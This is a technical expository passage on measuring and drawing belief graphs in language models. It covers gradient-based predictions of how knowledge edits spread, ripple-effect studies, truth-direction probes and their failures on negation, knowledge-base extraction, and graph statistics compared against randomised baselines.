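Let *f*ᵤ be the log-odds of "True" for a statement *u*. The model accepts *u* if *f*ᵤ is above zero and rejects it if *f*ᵤ is below zero. The gradient of *f*ᵤ, written ∇*f*ᵤ, is a list with one number for each weight in the model, which gives the rate at which *f*ᵤ rises as that weight increases. To raise *f*ᵤ with a small step of size η, a researcher adds η · ∇*f*ᵤ to the weights. The answer on another statement *v* depends on the same weights, so it changes too:

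change in *f*ᵥ ≈ η · (∇*f*ᵤ · ∇*f*ᵥ)

The expression in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with ∇*f*ᵤ = (2, 1) and ∇*f*ᵥ = (1, 2). The inner product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so a step of size 0.1 on *u* raises *f*ᵥ by 0.4. If *f*ᵥ was −0.3, it rises to 0.1 and the answer on *v* flips from "False" to "True". If it was −1.0, it rises only to −0.6 and the answer stays "False". An editing graph would have an arrow from *u* to *v* only in the first case, although the step on *u* raises *f*ᵥ by the same amount in both.

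This calculation doesn't use the meaning of the statements. Two answers affect each other if they depend on the same weights, which is the "shared parameters" definition of a connection.

Similar representations are one source of shared dependence. At the last layer, the log-odds are the inner product of a list of weights *w* and the statement's representation *h*. The gradient of *w* · *h* with respect to *w* is *h*, so these weights add *h*ᵤ · *h*ᵥ to the inner product of the two statements' gradients. An edit to one statement therefore tends to spread to others that the model represents similarly, even if they are logically unrelated. This could explain the senseless arrows in the FEVER graph.

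### What the formula implies for an editing graph

The following consequences are derivations from the formula, not experimental findings.

The inner product is the same in both orders, so a step of 0.1 on *v* also raises *f*ᵤ by 0.4. One-way arrows must therefore come from something else. Suppose *f*ᵤ is −1.0 and *f*ᵥ is −0.3, and the researcher repeats the step until the edited answer flips. Each step on *u* raises *f*ᵤ by 0.1 × (2² + 1²) = 0.5, so *f*ᵤ rises above zero after three steps. Those steps also raise *f*ᵥ by 1.2, so *v* flips too. Editing *v* takes only one step, which leaves *f*ᵤ at −0.6, so *u* does not flip. The graph has an arrow from *u* to *v* and none back, because *u* needed a larger edit and *v* was closer to the threshold.

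Confident answers should accordingly have more outgoing arrows, since they take more steps to reverse. The length of the gradient matters as well. For each unit of change in *f*ᵤ,

change in *f*ᵥ = (∇*f*ᵤ · ∇*f*ᵥ) / |∇*f*ᵤ|²

which is 4/5 = 0.8 in the example. If ∇*f*ᵤ were half as long, at (1, 0.5), the result would be 2/1.25 = 1.6. An answer that responds weakly to the weights is harder to edit, and editing it disturbs other answers more.

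Weakly held beliefs should have more incoming arrows than firmly held ones. Suppose edits to unrelated statements change *f*ᵥ by normally distributed random amounts with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. Such edits would flip a belief with log-odds of 0.1 (a confidence of 0.52) 42% of the time, one with log-odds of 1 (0.73) about 2% of the time, and one with log-odds of 2 (0.88) almost never. This would explain the fragile answers in the editing graphs. It would also explain why wrong beliefs changed more often, if models hold them less firmly.

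Influence of this kind need not be transitive. Take a third statement with the gradient (−1, 2). Its inner product with ∇*f*ᵥ is 3, but with ∇*f*ᵤ it is zero. A small edit to *u* moves *v*, and a small edit to *v* moves the third statement, but a small edit to *u* does not move the third statement.

The formula also shows how a general leaning towards "True" can create an apparent connection. Suppose the average gradient of many control statements, such as the one about the wells of Ombra, is (1.5, 1.5). A step on a typical control then raises *f*ᵥ by 0.1 × (1.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 2) = 0.45. The step on *u* raised it by 0.4, so the adjusted effect of *u* on *v* is 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, and the leaning accounts for the whole apparent connection.

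A researcher could test these predictions on the FEVER graph by computing 10,444 gradients, one per statement, and then doing simple arithmetic for each pair, instead of collecting 109 million answers. Each gradient contains 125 million numbers, so storing them all would take about 5 terabytes. Random projection, a standard way to shorten long lists of numbers while roughly preserving their inner products, would reduce this.

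### Evidence from studies of training

Research on how networks learn supports the formula for single small steps. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives a more general version, in which

change in log-probabilities at *v* ≈ −η · *A* · *K* · *G*

Here *G* is the gap between the model's prediction on *u* and the training target, *K* contains the inner products of the gradients, and *A* adjusts the result for the model's current prediction on *v*. The error shrinks with the square of the step size. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes that for a language model, this equation applies directly to the first token of a reply, so it suits one-word answers such as "True".

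Ren demonstrated the effect on a network that reads handwritten digits. After one training step on a "4", the network was more likely to label a "9" as a "4", but its predictions for a "0" hardly changed. As training went on, the sizes of the inner products changed a lot, while their ranking stayed fairly stable. The network connected images that look alike, and a language model might similarly connect statements that look alike. Ren used an unusually large step to make the effect visible, and warns that the terms left out of the formula can matter over a long training run.

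Whether the effect of a single step is symmetric depends on the scale used to measure it, so two sources that seem to disagree can both be right. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states a theorem that the effect is symmetric, whereas Ren describes the pairing of similar digits as "not strictly symmetric" because *A* and *G* differ between examples. Ordinary training raises the log-probability of "True" instead of the log-odds, which multiplies the step by 1 − P(True). With log-odds *f*ᵤ = −1.0 and *f*ᵥ = −0.3, this factor is 0.73 for *u* and 0.57 for *v*. A step on *u* then raises *f*ᵥ by 0.1 × 0.73 × 4 = 0.29, and a step on *v* raises *f*ᵤ by only 0.23. Measured as changes in the log-probability of "True", both effects are 0.17.

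Longer training can remove most of the symmetry, as it did for the traits that Hunter and colleagues trained. This is consistent with the formula, because the gradients change over many steps and drift isn't symmetric.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the same analysis to language models. They hypothesize that it may explain why, after further training, models more often give false answers to question A that use phrases or facts from the reply they learned for question B. In a belief graph, this would be a spurious edge from B to A. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, Ren and Sutherland also found that the relative influence of one example on others stayed roughly stable during this training. If that holds for factual beliefs, gradients measured before an edit should predict much of its effect.

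Influence functions come from related research. Ren describes the original method, which Koh and Liang published in 2017, as a way to trace a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) proposes measuring influence directly by training a model on one example and recording how its outputs change. This is almost the same as drawing the outgoing arrows of one node in an editing graph. The gradient formula approximates these measurements well as long as the model's outputs change roughly in proportion to the change in its weights. The paper suggests that influences may be easier to understand than the model's whole computation, and might help show whether a model can make basic logical inferences.

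### Gradient similarity and ripple effects

A 2024 study tested whether similar gradients predict which facts change together after an edit. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, used facts from RippleEdits, two models that are now old (GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B) and two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. For an edited fact *x* and a related fact *y*, they calculated

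GradSim(*x*, *y*) = (∇P*ₓ* · ∇P*ᵧ*) / (|∇P*ₓ*| · |∇P*ᵧ*|)

where P*ₓ* and P*ᵧ* are the probabilities of the two original answers. Dividing by the lengths keeps the result between −1 and 1. For the gradients (2, 1) and (1, 2), it is 4/5 = 0.8.

They then edited *x* and measured how well the change reached *y* in three ways: the share of 50 sampled replies that contained the new correct answer, the rise in that answer's log-probability, and that rise divided by the rise for the edited fact itself. GradSim correlated positively with all three measures, with correlations as high as 0.85.

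The highest correlation probably makes the relation look more regular than it is. The facts formed two separate clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts nothing within either one, so correlations within each cluster would be better evidence. As Qin and colleagues acknowledge, the study also doesn't show that similar gradients cause the change to spread.

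GradSim did not correlate significantly with the change in the answer's log-probability for facts that should have stayed the same, such as the name of Prince's mother. Qin and colleagues take this as confirmation that GradSim is specific to ripple effects. For a belief graph, this is a limitation, because GradSim helped to predict missing edges but not spurious ones. The formula suggests that it should predict both. But this was not a clean test of the formula, because neither ROME nor MEMIT takes an ordinary gradient step and GradSim ignores the lengths of the gradients.

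Qin and colleagues also examined three kinds of failure. Their running example is an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria.

- **Negation.** The edited models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria".
- **Over-rippling.** Asked what language he speaks, they also answered "Syria", when the edit would make "Arabic" the right answer.
- **Transfer between languages.** Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, often failed to apply an edit made in one language when it answered in the other.

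According to the paper's summary, these failures often occur with very low gradient similarity. But in its experiment on negation, a fact and its negation had very high gradient similarity, and their probabilities rose together.

Both findings make sense because low and high similarity cause different failures. If an answer should change but its gradient is nearly perpendicular to that of the edited fact, the edit barely affects it. This happened between languages, where GradSim was close to zero. A negation should move in the opposite direction from the fact, so its gradient should point the opposite way. If ∇*f*ᵤ is (2, 1), the ideal gradient for the negation is (−2, −1), and a step of 0.1 on *u* lowers the negation's log-odds by 0.5. If the negation instead has nearly the same gradient as *u*, the step raises its log-odds by about 0.5. Over-rippling combined the two problems, since the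 gradient of the wrong answer "Syria" was much more similar to that of the edited fact than the gradient of the right answer "Arabic" was.

The editing methods probably made the problem with negation worse. ROME and MEMIT change what the model retrieves when it processes the subject's name. In "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the name comes before "not", and information in these models moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The name therefore has the same representation with or without "not", and the edit has the same effect at that point. Only later layers and tokens could reverse that effect.

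A useful measure of connection therefore has to keep the sign. A similarity of 0.9 is correct for two wordings of one fact but badly wrong for a fact and its negation, so researchers can't tell from an edge's strength alone whether the edge is appropriate.

### Whether truth directions respect negation

Researchers can study a model's beliefs through its representations without changing its weights. Many have looked for a truth direction, a list of numbers *w* whose dot product with the representation *h* tends to be high when the model has just read a true statement and low when it has just read a false one. They find it by training a probe on the representations of statements with known truth values.

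*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises an influential criticism of this research. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two published kinds of probe and found that both failed on negated versions of the statements, even when the training data included negations. They also argued that a probe might detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as common belief in the statement.

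Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replied that the problem with negation lay in the models, not the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities and chemical elements, and tested them on the negations. The probes worked on none of the topics for Llama-2 7B, four for Llama-3.1 8B and all six for the chat version of Llama-3.1 70B. In the stronger models, simple and more elaborate probes performed similarly. Probes trained on the same architecture with random weights scored close to chance, so the original probes were detecting something that the model had learned.

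Bao and colleagues set a low bar for success, though. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, where AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass but would be too inaccurate to label the nodes of a belief graph.

Some probe failures depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar sentences. But on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to zero, meaning they almost always ranked false negations above true ones. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers handled negations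 well.

A probe that detected nothing would have an AUROC of 0.5, so an AUROC of zero means the probe consistently scored false statements above true ones. The early layers probably register whether the city and country match, and later layers process the "not". An early probe would therefore score "Paris is not in France" as true. At layer 12, a direction that reverses with negation and one that doesn't explained about equal shares of the difference between true and false statements. Bao and colleagues had used roughly this layer for the same size of model, so some of the failures they attributed to limited ability may be due to their choice of layer.

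Other logical operations give mixed results. Probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and", but in Llama-3.1 8B they did less well with "or" on three of Bao and colleagues' topics. Counting was harder. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, so the representations contained information about their truth. A probe trained on the version with two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements. No single direction seems to have marked truth for both versions. This is a problem for the uniformity condition on Herrmann and Levinstein's checklist, which requires one way of reading beliefs to work across subjects.

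The prompt also changes the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Every node in a belief graph therefore needs the same prompt, whether beliefs are measured with probes or by asking the model questions. These experiments covered models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger current models may behave differently.

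### True, false or neither

Another weakness of a single direction is that it treats every statement that isn't true as false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned to accept or reject. Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary probes often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained separate probes for true, false and neither.

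The directions for true and false were not opposites. For the best probe, the effective number of dimensions they spanned was 1.93, on a scale where 1 means they lie on a single line and 2 means they are perpendicular. Moving a representation away from "true" is therefore not the same as moving it towards "false".

The usual calculation of confidence assigns a number to any statement used as a node in a belief graph, including one about Staakess. A confidence of 0.5 may mean that the model has evidence on both sides or that it knows nothing about the subject. Nodes close to 0.5 collect incoming edges, so including statements the model knows nothing about will add many edges from which we can learn little about its beliefs. Removing the nodes that a three-way probe classifies as neither true nor false could help.

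Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the models use these directions. They stopped a sentence just before the word that would make it true or false, shifted the representation along the truth direction, and checked whether the correct word's probability changed more than a random control's. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for their own probe, 0.41 for an older probe and 0.16 for the simplest one. The older probe generalised poorly to other topics, so a direction can affect a model's output without being a reliable measure of truth.

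### What a shared direction shows about dependency

Even a perfect truth direction would give only the nodes of a belief graph, not its edges. "A viper is a vertebrate" and "Paris is in France" would both score high on it, though neither depends on the other. If sharing the direction counted as a connection, every true belief would be connected to every other one. To find a dependency, a researcher has to move one statement along the direction and check whether another statement also moves while unrelated statements stay where they are.

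Schouten and colleagues came closest to this by testing whether the probe's reading of one statement depends on an earlier statement in the same prompt. In one example, the question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. The premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter entail "December" and contradict "June".

The next table gives the average probabilities from one probe on Llama-2 7B. It had learned the truth direction from questions without any premises.

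| Prompt | Entailed answer | Contradicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No premise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The premises are correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| The premises are incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Premise dependence is 0.78 − 0.59 = 0.19 for the entailed answer. Both signs are right, so the direction responds to entailment and contradiction. But the entailed answer also became more likely when the prompt called the premises incorrect. The model may have ignored the prompt and relied on its own belief that the premises were true, or mentioning relevant facts may have been enough to make the answer more likely.

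For probes of this kind, unrelated sentences or random characters in place of the premises often moved the probability about as much as the real premises did. Probes trained on questions with premises did better, but for most of them irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of real premises. A graph based on such probes would need a control with irrelevant premises for every edge.

Schouten and colleagues then changed the representation of the premises without changing the text. In Llama-2 13B, they shifted it from the true side towards the false side by the distance between the average true statement and the average false one. Entailed answers became less probable and contradicted answers more probable, which a general leaning towards "True" or "False" could not explain. This is good evidence that a premise's position along the direction helps determine the position of what follows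 from it. But the largest change was only about ten percentage points, so much of the premise's effect probably does not depend on that position. Schouten and colleagues also measured the change with the probe, not with the model's replies.

These experiments concern premises in the prompt. A stored belief is harder to test this way because the model represents "A viper is a vertebrate" only when something leads it to. If the prompt asks only whether a viper has a brain, there may be no such representation to shift. A researcher would first have to show that the model works out internally that a viper is a vertebrate before answering, then alter that intermediate result and check whether the answer about the brain changes while the answer about venom does not.

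Schouten and colleagues suggest training probes to detect the relation between two sentences instead of the truth of each. Such a probe would read an edge directly from the model's representations. Researchers would still need to test whether the model uses that relation when it answers, since a model might represent that one sentence entails another and yet answer questions about them independently.

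## Summarising and drawing a large belief graph

A large belief graph has too many edges to read one by one, whichever method finds them. Spending five seconds on each arrow in the FEVER graph would take more than 100 days without a break. Researchers therefore have to rely on summaries and drawings, but duplicate statements, a loose threshold and unstable edges can distort both.

### Choosing the statements

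A graph shows connections only among the statements it includes, so a belief can look isolated because its neighbours are missing. Hase and colleagues took their statements from existing test sets. Researchers can now also use statements from large catalogues of a model's beliefs.

A program builds the GPTKB catalogues by asking a model for facts, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, as in Wikidata. The program then asks about every person, place or thing named in the answers, and repeats this with each new set of answers. According to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), the first run extracted 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini in 27 hours, for $3,500. For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000.

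Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) analysed the GPT-4.1 catalogue in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. It covers about 1.2 million people, and 31.5% of the nationalities in it are American. Another model compared sampled triples with web search results and judged about 75% of them true.

The catalogue also lacks many triples that logic requires. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but the spouse relation is only 16% complete in this sense. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 marriages, it gave the right name 9% of the time, no name 13% of the time and a wrong name otherwise. The model may be failing to recall the name rather than contradicting itself. A model that can't name someone's spouse might still say yes when asked whether the two people are married, and a belief graph records answers to yes-or-no questions like that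 one.

When such a catalogue is drawn as a network, its nodes are people, places and things, and each line is a belief. The network looks like a belief graph, but in a belief graph "Budapest is in Hungary" would be a single node rather than a line between two. Two beliefs whose lines meet at Budapest both involve the city, but the model wouldn't necessarily give up one if it lost the other. As Wang and colleagues found with Wikidata, closeness in this kind of network is a poor guide to which facts an edit will disturb.

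A catalogue can supply the nodes of a belief graph but not its edges. Symmetric relations such as marriage also supply pairs of statements known to entail each other. However, *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) warns that the model's answers depend on the prompt and give only a lower bound on what it knows. The model may therefore accept statements that aren't in the catalogue.

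### Merging duplicates

If "A viper is a vertebrate" and "Vipers are vertebrates" are separate nodes, editing either should change both. This adds two arrows between them that don't show how different beliefs are connected. Most other arrows to or from this belief will also appear twice, and the duplicates will close many two-step paths, which raises transitivity.

The opposite mistake is to treat different beliefs as one. For example, FEVER includes the claim "L.A. Guns is a tattoo shop", and Hase and colleagues point out that a tattoo shop and a metal band both have that name.

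In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) tried to avoid both mistakes when building GPTKB 2.0 with GPT-5.1 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini. When a new name comes up, the program finds the five most similar names already in the catalogue and gives the model their descriptions, along with the triple that contains the new name. The model can then identify "Munich", listed among an actor's notable works, as a film and not the city. This process reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. Hu and colleagues checked 100 merges of identical names and 100 merges of different names, and found 98 and 91 correct, respectively.

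The descriptions also affect whether anyone can judge a statement. A companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), reports that a model judged 92.8% of sampled triples true when it saw a description of the subject, but 80.0% without one. The statements in a belief graph should also identify their subjects clearly, because a model's answer to an ambiguous statement may change when it takes the statement to be about a different subject.

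A researcher can adapt this method by finding each statement's nearest neighbours and merging statements that entail each other. The different wordings are worth keeping as repeated measurements of one node. If the model accepts some wordings and rejects others, it has no stable verdict on that node.

### Setting a threshold and testing the edges

The control edits described earlier can help set the edge threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher edits 1,000 statements from the graph and 1,000 control statements. The edits to the graph's statements move 40,000 answers by more than 0.5 in log-odds, and the control edits move 10,000. About a quarter of the arrows at this threshold are therefore probably noise. At a threshold of 1.0, the counts might be 15,000 and 600, which would put the noise at 4%. The higher threshold loses some weak but real connections, so it makes sense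 to calculate each summary at several thresholds and distrust any conclusion that holds at only one.

The next step is to repeat the edits with other wordings and, if possible, on copies of the model trained from different random starting points, or seeds. An arrow that appears under only one wording probably depends more on the wording than on the belief, and one that appears in only one copy is probably due to chance in training.

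Fragile answers can make arrows look more stable than they are. Suppose a researcher builds graphs from five copies, each as dense as the FEVER graph, and keeps the arrows that appear in at least four. If the arrows were placed at random, only about 45 of the 109 million possible arrows would be kept. If the same tenth of the answers were fragile in every copy, and each of these flipped after a random 17% of edits, about 39,000 arrows would be kept, although none of them would reflect a special connection between two beliefs.

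### Six beliefs and their summaries

Suppose that after this cleaning, a graph has six beliefs and the arrows 1→2, 2→3, 1→3, 3→4, 4→5 and 5→6.

| Summary | Definition | Value in the example | What it could reveal about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-degree | Number of arrows leaving a node | 2 for belief 1, 0 for belief 6, 1 for the rest | Beliefs that change many others when edited, or edits that damage the model |
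| In-degree | Number of arrows arriving at a node | 2 for belief 3, 0 for belief 1, 1 for the rest | Beliefs that depend on many others, or fragile answers |
| Betweenness centrality | Number of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through this one | 6 for beliefs 3 and 4, 4 for belief 5, 0 for the rest | Beliefs that link separate parts of the graph |
| Communities | Groups with more arrows inside them than chance would give | Beliefs 1 to 3 and beliefs 4 to 6 | Topics, or similarly worded statements, that change together |
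| Transitivity | Share of two-step paths A→B→C that also have the arrow A→C | 1 of 5, or 20% | Whether effects carry along a chain |
| Match with entailments | Share of arrows that are known entailments, and share of known entailments that have arrows | Depends on the list of entailments | Whether the connections follow logic |

The five two-step paths are 1→2→3, 1→3→4, 2→3→4, 3→4→5 and 4→5→6. Only the first is closed, because 1→3 is the only shortcut in the graph. The graph has 6 of the 30 possible arrows, so its density is also 20%, and the score is no higher than a uniformly random graph would give.

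Betweenness is hard to interpret in an editing graph. The graph has no arrow from 1 to 4 because editing belief 1 did not change the model's answer on belief 4. The path 1→3→4 still adds to the betweenness of belief 3, as if belief 1 affected belief 4 through it. Betweenness makes more sense in a graph of avowed rules, where a path is a chain of inferences that the model could follow.

To measure how well the arrows match logical entailments, suppose the entailments are 1→2, 2→3, 1→3 and 6→5. Half of the graph's arrows are entailments, and three of the four entailments have arrows. If the arrows were placed at random, each entailment would have only a 20% chance of having one.

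For most pairs of statements, there is no list of entailments to check the arrows against. A researcher could instead show people pairs of statements, half of them connected in the graph, and ask them to guess which have arrows. If the connections make no sense, people should be right about half the time. This would be a stronger test than looking at a drawing, because the judges couldn't see an arrow first and then invent a reason for it.

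### Comparing the graph with randomised copies

A fairer baseline is a null model that keeps every node's in-degree and out-degree. To generate a graph from it, a program starts with the real graph and repeatedly picks two arrows, say 1→2 and 4→5, and swaps their targets to get 1→5 and 4→2. It skips any swap that would point a node at itself or duplicate an existing arrow. After many swaps, any remaining pattern is due only to the degrees and chance. The researcher generates perhaps 1,000 such graphs and checks how often their transitivity is at least as high as the real graph's.

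For six beliefs, we can list every graph with the same degrees as the example. There are 69, counting the original. Their average transitivity is only 3%, compared with 20% for the example, but nine of the 69 have a closed path, so a graph picked at random from the list has a 13% chance of scoring at least 20%. The example's one closed path is therefore too little evidence to support a conclusion.

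In a large graph, highly connected beliefs have the opposite effect and raise the score expected by chance. The fragile answers described earlier do this by ending many two-step paths. Beliefs with many outgoing arrows add to the effect, because they start many such paths and are likely to have an arrow to the last belief anyway. If *s*_out is the average of the squared out-degrees divided by the square of the average out-degree, and *s*_in is the same for in-degrees, then

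expected transitivity ≈ density × *s*_out × *s*_in

Both factors equal 1 when all beliefs have the same degree. Suppose the density is 2%, a tenth of the beliefs send half of the arrows, and a tenth receive half. Both factors are then about 2.8, and the expected transitivity is about 15%, even though chains have no special tendency to close. The formula is unsuitable for very small graphs or for graphs whose best-connected beliefs have arrows to or from most of the others, so the researcher needs the swaps for those.

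Calculating transitivity can take longer than building the graph. Hase and colleagues spent 45 hours calculating it for 4,000 LeapOfThought statements, so repeating the calculation for 1,000 randomised graphs would be impractical. But a random sample of 10,000 two-step paths would estimate the score to within about one percentage point.

Modularity, a common measure of how well a graph divides into communities, is the share of arrows that stay inside a community minus the share expected in random graphs with the same degrees. In the six-node example, five of the six arrows (83%) stay inside their community, compared with about 50% expected, so the modularity is 0.33. Programs that look for communities try many divisions and keep the one with the highest score, so they can find communities even in a random graph. The researcher should therefore run the same program on the randomised copies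 as a baseline.

### Lessons from networks of human attitudes

Sociologists have used some of these summaries to study political attitudes. Vaisey and Boutyline (2017), in *Belief Network Analysis*, asked which belief is at the centre of Americans' politics, and Boutyline (2017), in *Theories and Methods for a Cognitive Macro-Sociology of Culture*, sets out the method and its checks. The linguist George Lakoff proposed one candidate, ideas about strict or nurturing parents, which he argues people use to think about government. The rival theory is that people first come to see themselves as liberal or conservative and then adopt the opinions that go with that identity.

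The central belief doesn't always have the highest total correlation with the other beliefs. Suppose a central belief leads to two others, each of which leads to three more, and each step adds as much random variation as the central belief has. The two intermediate beliefs then have slightly higher total correlations than the central one, because each correlates strongly with the three beliefs it leads to.

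Betweenness can still find the centre. Boutyline defines the length of a line as 1/*r*², where *r* is the correlation, so strong correlations make short lines. In this example, two final beliefs from different branches correlate at 1/3, so the line between them has a length of 9. Each correlates at about 0.58 with the central belief, so the route through the centre is shorter, with a length of 3 + 3 = 6.

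In the graph this method produced from 40 beliefs in a 2000 survey of 1,543 Americans, political identity was on 35% of the shortest paths, and the three parenting beliefs together were on 7%. This supports the theory that political identity is central, rather than Lakoff's theory that parenting beliefs are, though correlations can't show that changing people's identity would change their opinions. With a language model, a researcher could edit the central belief and check whether the others change.

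To test this result, Vaisey and Boutyline redrew the sample of people 1,000 times, and identity was the most central every time. Earlier work had found that betweenness can change when nodes are added or removed, so they also repeated the analysis on random sets of 28 beliefs, and identity reliably stayed at the centre. When they left identity out, no other belief took its place. Five were statistically indistinguishable from the most central, so ranking the other beliefs would have meant little. Anyone who claims to have found a model's "core" beliefs should show that they remain the most central when the set of statements changes.

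A researcher can compare the correlations in different personas before pooling their answers, because opposite correlations in two personas could cancel out and hide both edges. Vaisey and Boutyline made this comparison between demographic groups such as men and women. In 43 of 45 comparisons, at least 95% of the correlations that were significant in both groups had the same sign. The groups differed mainly in how strongly their beliefs were connected. The sociologists Baldassarri and Goldberg had concluded that Americans fall into three groups that organise their political beliefs differently. Boutyline objects that their clustering method may find groups where none exist, and reports that a single group fit the data better by standard measures.

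More tightly connected attitudes may also be stronger. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017) examines 18,795 people's views of American presidential candidates and reports that densely connected attitudes were more stable and had more effect on behaviour. The results of Xu and colleagues hint that something similar may be true of language models, but this is still a guess.

### Drawing the graph

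A drawing of all 1.88 million FEVER arrows would be unreadable, so Hase and colleagues drew only nine statements. They say, and repeat in their slides, that they did not choose these at random. At the graph's density, nine random statements would have about one arrow among them on average. The nine in the drawing have at least three, so the drawing makes the model's beliefs look more closely connected than they are.

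Random selections can mislead in the other direction. Hase and colleagues also drew three random sets of 20 statements, and noted in the captions that every statement has at least one connection in the full graph. If the arrows were spread evenly, about half of the statements in such a drawing would have no arrows, because nearly all of their neighbours would be outside it. A random subgraph shows roughly how dense the full graph is, but not how many connections a belief has.

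A clustered layout works well for a few dozen beliefs. The layout program treats edges as springs, so connected nodes move together and the rest drift apart. Boutyline's drawing of the 40 political beliefs has one cluster about welfare and the size of government and another about religion, abortion and gay rights, with political identity between them. The drawing omits correlations below 0.15 to stay legible, which removes every line between the parenting beliefs and the welfare cluster. The centrality scores still include those weak correlations, so readers can't work out the scores from the picture.

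Distances in a spring layout usually have no exact meaning. *Getting started with ResIN* describes a method that is meant to make them meaningful. Each possible answer is a separate node, and only positively correlated answers attract each other. *A broken egg of US political beliefs* reports that this method shows the dynamics of polarisation in much more detail than the older one. The method would add little to a graph of true-or-false answers, because the correlations of "False" are those of "True" with the sign reversed. It could be more useful if the model can also answer "neither".

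A matrix is better for thousands of beliefs. Each row is an edited belief, each column is a belief that may change, and a dark cell marks an arrow. Sorting the rows by out-degree and the columns by in-degree makes damaging edits appear as dark horizontal bands and fragile answers as dark vertical ones. Sorting both by community makes groups appear as dark squares along the diagonal. The full FEVER matrix has 109 million cells, so in an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each pixel would show the average of about 109 cells.

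To examine one correction, it is best to draw only the corrected belief's neighbourhood. The GPTKB 2.0 website presents its catalogue this way. Its page about Budapest lists facts about the city, links to the things they mention, and shows how the program decided which names refer to the city. A similar page for a belief graph could list the answers that changed after an edit, with the old and new confidence for each and the change after a typical control edit. The page should show the strongest effects first and include the number omitted.
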